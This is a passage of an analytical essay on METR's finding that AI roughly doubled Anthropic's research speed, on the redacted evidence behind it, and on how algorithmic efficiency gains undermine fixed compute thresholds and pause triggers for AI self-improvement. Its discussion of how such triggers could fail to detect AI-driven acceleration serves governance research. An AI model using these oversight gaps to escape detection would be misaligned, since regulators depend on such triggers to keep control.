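Some of the evidence for this is public. The faster trend started at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI had sped up their work considerably, and one said this had helped people find promising directions, by giving Claude ten ideas at a time and seeing which worked. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research work that Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost none early in 2026 to about a quarter by August.

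The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. A comment posted after METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous AI writer, proposes reinforcement learning as one such cause. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain that. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by about the same amount. On this view, the simplest explanation is that Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

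Rodriguez reports that METR considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, and decided that these might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, apparently without much help from AI agents, which counts against this argument. METR may have had a good answer in the material that Anthropic removed, but without that material, the 80% figure is considerably less certain than the finding about compute.

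Some of Anthropic's own researchers gave other explanations for the acceleration. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Anthropic redacted a third researcher's favourite explanation, leaving only the description that it was not AI.

### Doubts about the size of the acceleration

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that progress has sped up but thinks the chart exaggerates it. He points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs tend to produce one-off jumps in ability. Rodriguez reports that Ord, after allowing for a jump, estimates that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. In a forum post, dprkay gets 1.63 with a jump at Mythos, and 1.69 if the faster trend starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model.

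If Ord is right, training compute revealed part of what happened, because the larger run was visible in the count. dprkay asks whether METR's finding rules out only a lasting increase in compute growth and still allows for one unusually large run. The essay's estimate of 10^27 FLOP puts Mythos close to the industry trend, which is evidence against an unusual run, although according to the essay the model could still be above Anthropic's own trend. Anthropic has not published the compute figures that would probably settle this.

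If compute and algorithms contribute equally at the start, as before, even a 1.4-fold speed-up in overall progress would require algorithmic progress to be 1.8 times as fast, assuming compute growth does not speed up. A trigger based only on the growth of training compute would also fail to detect this acceleration.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic did not redact, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of AI research appeared in the last section, expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced after checking what he could with public data. His check is useful because it didn't rely on Anthropic's index, but public data can't show whether AI caused the doubling.

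Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. If the earlier rate were only 20% higher, the estimated speed-up would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the speed-up, along with the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check and the possible influence of factors other than AI.

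It also gives reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated what models can do in practice. In mathematics, for example, improvement on tests has not sped up much, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, expects the error to be in the other direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares benchmark-based forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Real research tasks are messier than test tasks, and the ones AI systems can complete are much shorter. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If AI's usefulness in research grows that slowly, better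 models speed up research only weakly, and a rising index is a poor guide to that effect.

Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He also measures how much AI can do by itself, while Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration it measured came mainly from AI helping people. An assistant that cannot finish a long project may still save its user a lot of time. His evidence therefore counts more against expecting fully automated research soon than against the speed-up METR measured. METR reports that AI cannot yet make very important contributions to the central parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers see early signs of such contributions.

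### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says it could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, but ETV Bharat quotes METR's warning that the public has to rely on METR's judgement "more than we consider ideal".

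Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied the same day. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was concerned about. He thinks Anthropic made the right choice, though the company is still weighing it.

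His argument is convincing for descriptions of training methods, which competitors could copy. It is less convincing for a broad figure such as the annual growth of training compute, although a competitor might learn something even from that. Even the full report would not have ended the disagreement. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine it.

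### From the February risk report to the August one

METR had already reviewed two of Anthropic's accounts of automated research. The first was in the February 2026 risk report, where Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with this conclusion, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests, that Opus 4.6 could not do the research. It disagreed with Anthropic's argument, which relied partly on a staff survey with too few people and poorly designed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

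METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. That is close to what METR believes it found eight months later. Outsiders had little chance to look for such a speedup using the published report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report depended heavily on nonpublic evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

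By August, Anthropic had acknowledged in a new risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It was less confident in that judgement than before, because its models were doing so well on its clearest tests that the tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic had chosen a doubling of speed as an early warning threshold, at which it had promised stronger security and monitoring.

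METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its assessment, agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But it finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". In February METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence but supported its conclusion. Now it also doubts one of the conclusions, and says the public August report understated the acceleration overall.

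The public report put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez writes that METR got 1.97 when it ran Anthropic's private numbers, so the public statement was correct by a margin of 1.5%. Measurements of this kind are not nearly that precise. METR's later estimate of 1.9 has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the 1.97 result is similarly uncertain, it provides very little evidence about whether the true figure was above or below 2.

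McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its scaling policy. The company has addressed part of this in documents for its stock market listing. Cotra quotes one from early November, which says Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, though she thought it had already done so. According to Rodriguez, a later filing says the company has crossed it, based on both its current rate of progress and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic has not said what it will do as a result, only that it is evaluating the implications.

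## How fast do algorithmic gains erode a fixed threshold?

If METR is right about Anthropic, better methods sped up the company's progress without faster growth in training compute. Better methods also weaken any threshold that lawmakers set as a fixed amount of compute. A limit of 10^26 FLOP is meant to cover the systems developers could build with that much compute when lawmakers set it, but each year developers can build equivalent systems with less.

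Nobody knows how fast algorithmic gains reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction each year. Over three years, a 3-fold annual reduction compounds to 27-fold, and a 60-fold annual reduction to more than 200,000-fold.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

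The simplest method is to compare how much compute developers needed in different years to reach the same level of performance. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 by rebuilding 15 popular models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months.

That result depends on the target, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out. An old method can often reach an easy target with some extra compute, so newer methods look only a little better, but it might need enormously more compute to reach a hard target, which makes better algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress. A later study of image recognition, cited by Tadepalli, found that efficiency doubled every nine months, with an interval of four to 25 months.

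The other method is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this for language models in 2024, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which is the source of the most widely quoted figure. They started from a scaling law for a model's prediction error:

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants. They then assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more useful by a fixed percentage every year. Suppose one parameter is now as useful as 1.5 were last year, and one token is as useful as two were. A developer can then match last year's model with two-thirds of the parameters and half the tokens. Training compute is about 6 x N x D, so it falls to a third of last year's amount.

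An analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year that most writers round to 3. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or roughly 6-fold to 2-fold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses that range.

Both methods need a training compute estimate, a capability score and a release date for each model. Anson Ho, who worked on several of these studies, explains in a February 2026 Epoch AI article that the first two are often missing. Developers keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so they can't show a long trend.

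### Why the estimates disagree

The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, and its data end before the first reasoning models. Later estimates are meant to cover more of the training process. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker put the gain at 3.5-fold a year for the whole process. In December 2025, the Epoch AI paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index reported a gain of about 6-fold a year with its main method, and 10-fold and 20-fold with two others. The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft treaty.

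| Estimate | What it covers | Annual reduction in compute | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64, after an update to the data |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Whole process | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho's best guess, February 2026 | All training compute | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
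| MIRI, December 2025 | Catching up with an existing capability | 16-fold or 60-fold | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |

The ranges overlap so much that the estimates are largely consistent. Ho's range is an 80% interval based on judgement, and he acknowledges that arbitrary factors might change his answer.

Ho also notes that one of his own papers assumed all companies have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, for instance, the paper may attribute gains from better methods to compute. Whitfill argues that correcting for such differences could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine, or raise it substantially.

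Test scores can also mislead, because developers sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and the improvement may not carry over to other work. This would make efficiency appear to rise faster than it does, although Ho thinks the effect is fairly small.

Direct comparisons give lower figures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho reports that this improvement equals 2- to 5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues give a 700-fold gain for matching GPT-2's text prediction between 2019 and 2026, which is about 2.5-fold a year.

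A tenfold annual gain is also hard to explain by better algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At that rate, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs are not very different. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including text written by other models. Estimates of "algorithmic" progress usually include such gains, as does the definition of algorithmic efficiency used here, because better data also reduces the training compute needed.

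### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher measured only catching up, which means reaching a capability that some model already has, using less compute than that model took. This is probably faster than moving the frontier, which means reaching a capability that no model has yet. A company that is catching up can train on the leading model's outputs and copy methods that have become public, and it already knows the goal is achievable.

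Catching up is also easier to measure. For each score on a combined index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He fitted a line to them to estimate how quickly the required compute fell. The median across score levels was a 16-fold reduction per year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted more was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

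The results varied enormously between levels. The compute needed fell about 9-fold a year at one level and 30,000-fold at another, where the trend relied on six models released within seven months. Ho gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to a factor of about 240 million in a year.

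A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high results. When Scher removed both, the weighted average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to the tests. The critic did agree that 3-fold was too low an estimate of catch-up progress, and expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in a year.

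Frontier efficiency is harder to measure because a direct comparison would require training a model with 2023 methods until it matched the best model of 2026, which might take thousands of times as much compute as any 2023 run. Nobody can do that, so researchers train small models with old and new methods and extrapolate to larger ones.

The relevant rate depends on the threshold's purpose. If a law aims to cover every model as capable as today's most worrying ones, its threshold weakens as fast as the compute needed to match those models falls. But the first AI able to drive self-improvement will have no earlier example to copy, so the compute needed to build it depends on efficiency at the frontier. For that, the estimates of 3- to 10-fold are probably a better guide than 60-fold.

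### What happens to 10^26 FLOP

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / r^t FLOP in t years.

| Annual reduction | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 x 10^25 | 1.1 x 10^25 | 3.7 x 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 x 10^25 | 2.8 x 10^24 | 4.6 x 10^23 | 15 months |
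| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 12 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 x 10^24 | 3.9 x 10^23 | 2.4 x 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 x 10^24 | 2.8 x 10^22 | 4.6 x 10^20 | 7 months |

If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability would fall from 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in American state laws, to below 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in a little over two years. At 10-fold a year, it would fall to the EU's threshold in one year.

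The cost of reaching a given capability also falls. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 FLOP run costs $70 million. Even with no drop in chip prices, a run of equal capability three years later would cost $2.6 million if algorithmic efficiency improved 3-fold a year, and $70,000 if it improved 10-fold a year.

As algorithmic gains reduce the compute needed for training, monitoring also eventually becomes difficult. *The Closing Window* describes two stages. At first, governments can respond by lowering the threshold for the large clusters they already monitor. Later, developers can train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and lowering the threshold doesn't help. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored could perform 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. If algorithmic efficiency improved 10-fold a year, after three years that would be enough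 to match a model that had once taken 10^26 FLOP.

MIRI's proposed ceiling already leaves less margin than it did in August 2025, when it was about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a developer could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 within the ceiling one year after that date. At 16-fold a year, this would take five months. Neither the ceiling nor the research ban meant to prevent such gains is in force.

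These calculations treat capability as a single quantity, but training compute may become an unreliable indicator of some abilities sooner than others. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest scores that models with a given amount of pre-training compute could reach on six benchmarks. Using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, they fitted the relationship to older models and tested it on newer ones. The relationship still held on four of the six benchmarks, with errors below 2%. In mathematics, the highest score attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising.

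That result is hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain in everything. It suggests that a fixed threshold could remain a fair guide to some abilities while becoming a poor one for mathematical reasoning. AI research probably has more in common with mathematics than with most standard language tests, so this is a bad sign for a trigger meant to detect self-improvement. However, none of the benchmarks measures AI research directly.

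### Gains that depend on scale

The erosion table also assumes that a new method helps small and large training runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, found that many of the most important methods don't. The 2024 estimate implies that pre-training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To trace the source of this gain, Gundlach's team removed important innovations from a modern model and found that, at small scale, they accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. The team estimated that other innovations in the literature added less than another 10-fold, for a total below 100-fold.

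They then compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 x 10^16. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied the advantage by about 2.6. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of the research, suggests that what looks like algorithmic progress may be driven by compute scaling rather than by many small inventions.

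Developers far below a threshold would gain much less from these methods than developers just below it. Suppose new methods make a run of 10^25 FLOP ten times as efficient, but a run of 10^23 FLOP only 1.6 times as efficient. The larger developer can then match an old run of 10^26 FLOP, while the smaller one can match only 1.6 x 10^23. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach's team estimates a pre-training gain of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over three years, those rates compound to 3.4-fold for the small developer and 16-fold for the large one.

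Small developers may also depend on large ones for new methods. Josephson reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. A small laboratory would struggle to discover such a method but could adopt it once someone else published it.

If this is right, a company that has a large cluster and trains just under the limit is a more immediate worry than a small group with a few chips. A limit on training compute might also erode more slowly than past estimates suggest, because those estimates come from years in which the largest runs grew about fourfold a year.

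The evidence for scale dependence has gaps. Gundlach's team ran experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated the results to 10^23 FLOP, which is a thousand times below the American thresholds. They did not test better data or post-training, which may help small runs as much as large ones.

### More capability from the same training compute

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute, which lets a model reason for longer, is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute gains 4 x 0.7 = 2.8 orders of magnitude. It then performs like a model trained with about 6 x 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27.

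Many techniques stop helping after a certain amount of extra reasoning, so the rule can't hold indefinitely. Ord notes that companies were quickly raising that limit. Longer reasoning helps most when someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Much of AI research is programming with measurable results, so it should benefit more than most work. A company could reserve the extra compute for its most important research problems.

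Longer reasoning can feed back into training as well. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. A model suggested moves, and a search program called it thousands of times to look further ahead. Together they played 25,000 games against themselves, and DeepMind trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved model could guide a better search, and the cycle repeated. Ord thinks a similar loop in language models could become a form of recursive self-improvement.

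Distillation reduces training compute more directly. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger language model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. But distillation mainly reproduces what the larger model can already do. It could help a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, or help a competitor catch up, without advancing frontier capabilities.

Post-training can improve the capabilities of frontier models. Ho reports that the first reasoning models gained about as much on difficult science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute.

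GPT-5 shows how these methods can separate capability from compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier in 2025. A signal set to trigger at the next record-sized run would not have triggered for GPT-5. One commenter on Scher's post speculates that OpenAI could not have made GPT-5 without first training GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not published the details. If the commenter is right, Aguirre's method, which also counts compute from earlier models that helped produce a new one, would have given GPT-5 the higher total.

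### Hooker's objection and the reply

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued broadly against compute thresholds in 2024. In a passage quoted by Ansari, she wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She also called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her evidence. Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. These examples show that size is a poor guide to capability, but they are weaker evidence about compute, because a developer can train a small model on far more data. Cohere's objection that no existing model was likely to reach the thresholds is out of date, since the largest runs have probably passed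 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds, which they would use only as a first filter. They expect efficiency gains to weaken a threshold gradually, and point out that a regulator may also have reasons to raise it, for example if models just above it turn out to be harmless.

Defenders of thresholds can add that better methods also help the largest developers. Suppose one company trains with 10^27 FLOP and another with 10^26. If both become ten times as efficient, the first still has ten times the effective compute of the second. Methods that help more at larger scales would widen its lead. The largest runs should therefore keep producing the most capable models, so a regulator who watches them will usually be watching the right companies.

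This argument is good but has exceptions. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute, and OpenAI's larger model was not its best. Companies also keep their best methods secret, so their efficiency improves at different rates.

### Why the reply doesn't rescue a trigger

The reply is about which models are most capable. A pause trigger has to detect when any model becomes capable enough to speed up AI research, and a ranking of models doesn't show whether one has reached that level.

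Suppose the largest run today uses 10^26 FLOP, and the first model able to drive self-improvement would take 1,000 times as much with today's methods. The largest runs grow fourfold each year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and reaches the required level in 2.8 years, when the largest run uses 4.7 x 10^27 FLOP. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, effective compute grows 40-fold a year and reaches that level in 1.9 years, when the largest run uses 1.3 x 10^27 FLOP.

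A signal set at 4.7 x 10^27 FLOP would trigger on time in the first case and 11 months late in the second. If training runs stopped growing while efficiency rose tenfold a year, self-improvement would begin after three years and the signal would never trigger. In all three cases, the largest run could still produce the most capable model.

Self-improvement would make the error worse, because efficiency would rise faster just when the trigger was needed. Cotra estimates that algorithms at Anthropic are now improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. If so, efficiency that used to triple each year would now rise 16- to 27-fold, and a fixed threshold could erode as much in one year as it previously did in two and a half to three.

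Smaller developers would then start to catch up, even if the leading companies paused in time. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would need about 25 months to match them if the required compute fell 3-fold a year, and 10 months if it fell 16-fold. Catching up would probably take longer if the leaders kept their newest models and methods secret, because the smaller developer would have less to copy.

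## Can a threshold be indexed to effective compute?

Lawmakers can respond to erosion by lowering the threshold. If new methods halve the compute that a given capability requires, they can halve the limit, and the best model a developer may train stays about as capable as before. The result is an indexed threshold. If T0 is the original limit and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to the year when the limit took effect, the new limit is

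T = T0 / A

and the permitted effective compute, T x A, stays at T0. The division is easy, but someone has to supply the value of A. That value has to be right just when AI begins to change how fast A grows.

### Schedules and official reviews

The simplest approach is to write scheduled reductions in the compute threshold into the agreement. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train an AI system, which governments would lower over the following years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms. He didn't specify the starting ceiling or the rate of reduction, both of which a treaty would need. With a fixed schedule, nobody would have to measure algorithmic efficiency after the treaty took effect, so a company couldn't delay a reduction by withholding data. Developers would also know years ahead how much compute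 they could use.

Legislators can instead leave the number to officials. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) argues that hardware doesn't belong on that list, because a better chip makes 10^25 FLOP cheaper without making the resulting model more capable. In late 2026 the EU's limit was still 10^25 FLOP. When the Commission does propose a new number, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend this by another three. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, a limit that was right when proposed will be 1.7 times too high after a six-month wait.

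California's SB 53 gives officials less power to change its threshold. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, including the 10^26 FLOP threshold for a frontier model. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

Heim prefers this kind of review to a formula. He argues that algorithmic gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, because society may get better at handling models of a given capability. This argument makes sense for a law about misuse but is less convincing for a pause trigger, because a model that can speed up AI research keeps that ability however well society adapts.

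### Inferring effective compute from performance

The alternative is to measure efficiency and calculate the limit from the result. Developers can't measure effective compute directly, so they infer it from a model's performance. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, effective compute has increased by a factor of K if a model performs as well as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute.

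To find K, a developer trains a series of models with the old methods, using increasing amounts of compute, and fits a curve relating compute to loss, or prediction error. It then trains a model with the new methods, measures its loss, and uses the curve to find how much compute the old methods would need to reach the same loss. That amount is the new model's effective compute. Dividing it by the compute actually used to train the new model gives the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

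The curve is very flat, so small errors in loss become large errors in compute. Some loss is irreducible, because no model can predict text perfectly. Suppose the rest, the reducible loss, falls as compute to the power -0.05. If new methods lower reducible loss by a fraction d with no change in training compute, the efficiency gain is

(1 - d)^(-1/0.05) = (1 - d)^(-20)

A 5% drop in reducible loss means a 2.8-fold gain in effective compute, a 4% drop means a 2.3-fold gain, and a 6% drop means a 3.4-fold gain. If the same one-percentage-point error occurred two years in a row, the estimated gain over both years could be as low as 5-fold or as high as 12-fold.

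The irreducible loss is itself an estimate, and the calculated efficiency gain depends on it. Suppose a model's total loss falls from 2.000 to 1.985. If the irreducible loss is 1.7, reducible loss has fallen 5%, from 0.300 to 0.285, and efficiency has risen 2.8-fold. If it is 1.6, reducible loss has fallen 3.75% and efficiency has risen 2.1-fold. Researchers usually estimate the exponent and the irreducible loss together, so errors in the two may partly cancel, but an auditor who fitted the curve differently could reach a different limit in good faith.

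A capability index is closer to what a pause is about, but it isn't more precise. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 2.7-fold increase in training compute raises the score by about 6.5 points. If a model scores x points higher than the old methods would have with the same compute, its effective compute has grown by a factor of about e^(x/6.5). If the true advantage is 6.5 points, an error of up to two points either way puts the estimated factor anywhere from 2.0 to 3.7.

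The choice of test also matters. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that loss falls smoothly with compute, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. In its example, early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 x 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. An index based on loss would have risen steadily throughout.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. Effective compute would then have a different value for each. A pause trigger needs the value for narrow capabilities, which a general index would understate if it gave most of its weight to other work. The index would also have to specify a scale of training run, since many methods help large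 runs more than small ones. A single official figure would therefore lower the limit too slowly for some developers and too fast for others.

Training also continues after pretraining, but Anthropic measured effective compute only through pretraining. It had no metric for later gains from fine-tuning, better prompting and the software that lets a model act as an agent, so it tracked those by elapsed time, in months. A limit indexed to this measure of effective compute would not count any improvement from reinforcement learning.

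Companies also have commercial reasons to keep effective compute secret. If a company reports a run of 10^27 FLOP with an effective compute of 5 x 10^28, its competitors learn that its methods are 50 times as efficient as the base year's. Heim worries that publishing such figures would intensify competition. He also notes that a developer usually knows raw compute before training but has to analyse the trained model to establish effective compute. A developer can forecast effective compute from smaller runs, but the forecast is least reliable for new methods. If a threshold relies on direct measurements of effective compute, it is therefore harder to stop a run before the model exists.

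For these reasons Heim recommends effective compute only for use inside companies, at least for now. He thinks further research might produce a standard basket of benchmarks that would make the metric something like the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

### Effective compute in company policies

Several companies used effective compute internally, mostly to decide when to test their models again. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, released in December 2023, OpenAI committed to running evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques, whichever came first.

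How often these rules require tests depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that frontier training compute had been growing 4.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold, or about 12-fold combined. The table shows how long each increase would take at that rate and at twice the pace, 12-fold every six months (about 140-fold a year).

| Company | Increase that calls for tests | Time at 12-fold a year | Time at twice the pace |
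|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2-fold | 3.4 months | 1.7 months |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4-fold | 6.7 months | 3.4 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6-fold | 8.7 months | 4.4 months |

A rule of this kind has an advantage over a fixed testing schedule, because tests become more frequent as progress speeds up, without anyone amending the policy. It also tolerates measurement errors, since a company that misjudges a fourfold increase in effective compute only tests its model somewhat early or late.

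Anthropic's 2024 policy also had a stricter rule that could pause training. If the company had a model that needed better security than it could provide, it would monitor the capabilities of any new model during pre-training. If the new model's effective compute reached that of the existing one, Anthropic would pause the run until its security was good enough. This was an effective-compute trigger for a pause, though it covered only one company and only security. It avoided most measurement problems because Anthropic would have compared two of its own models on the same tests. For a similar rule to cover rival companies, they would first have to agree on a common baseline.

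Anthropic's original 2023 policy required a safety buffer of six times the effective compute between a model that passed its tests and one that might be dangerous. Anthropic (2026) explains in the policy's version history that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer. The company couldn't predict it confidently with its techniques, so staff relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic removed the requirement in October 2024.

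A critic in *anthropic rewrote its rsp* pointed out that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a model had passed the fourfold mark, and argued for a firm commitment to full tests at least every six months. In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee acknowledged that earlier evaluations had significantly under-elicited the models, failing to bring out everything they could do. The employee thought this was safe because the models were still far from the thresholds. The error would matter more for a compute limit indexed to efficiency, because tests that understate capability also understate efficiency and leave the limit too high.

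The current policies no longer include the multiples. OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped them when they revised their frameworks in 2025. Under the 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges to be significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. These companies had all the data that a regulator would lack, but they still replaced the measurement with judgement. Some of them may have wanted more freedom, but Anthropic's experience with its buffer suggests that the measurement was also hard.

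### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's 2024 policy also used effective compute in its threshold for AI that can do AI research. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic defined this acceleration as the effective training compute of the world's most capable model growing as much in one year as it had in an average two-year period between early 2018 and early 2024.

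The number came from three estimates. Training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold, and improvements after pre-training were worth another 3-fold:

4.2 x 2.8 x 3 ≈ 35

Two years at that rate give 35^2, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

Squaring the annual rate makes the threshold very sensitive to errors in that rate. Anthropic called the 3-fold figure for later improvements an informal estimate. The threshold should have been about 550 if the true figure were 2-fold, and about 3,500 if it were 5-fold. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic counted this kind of improvement in months because it had no way to measure it.

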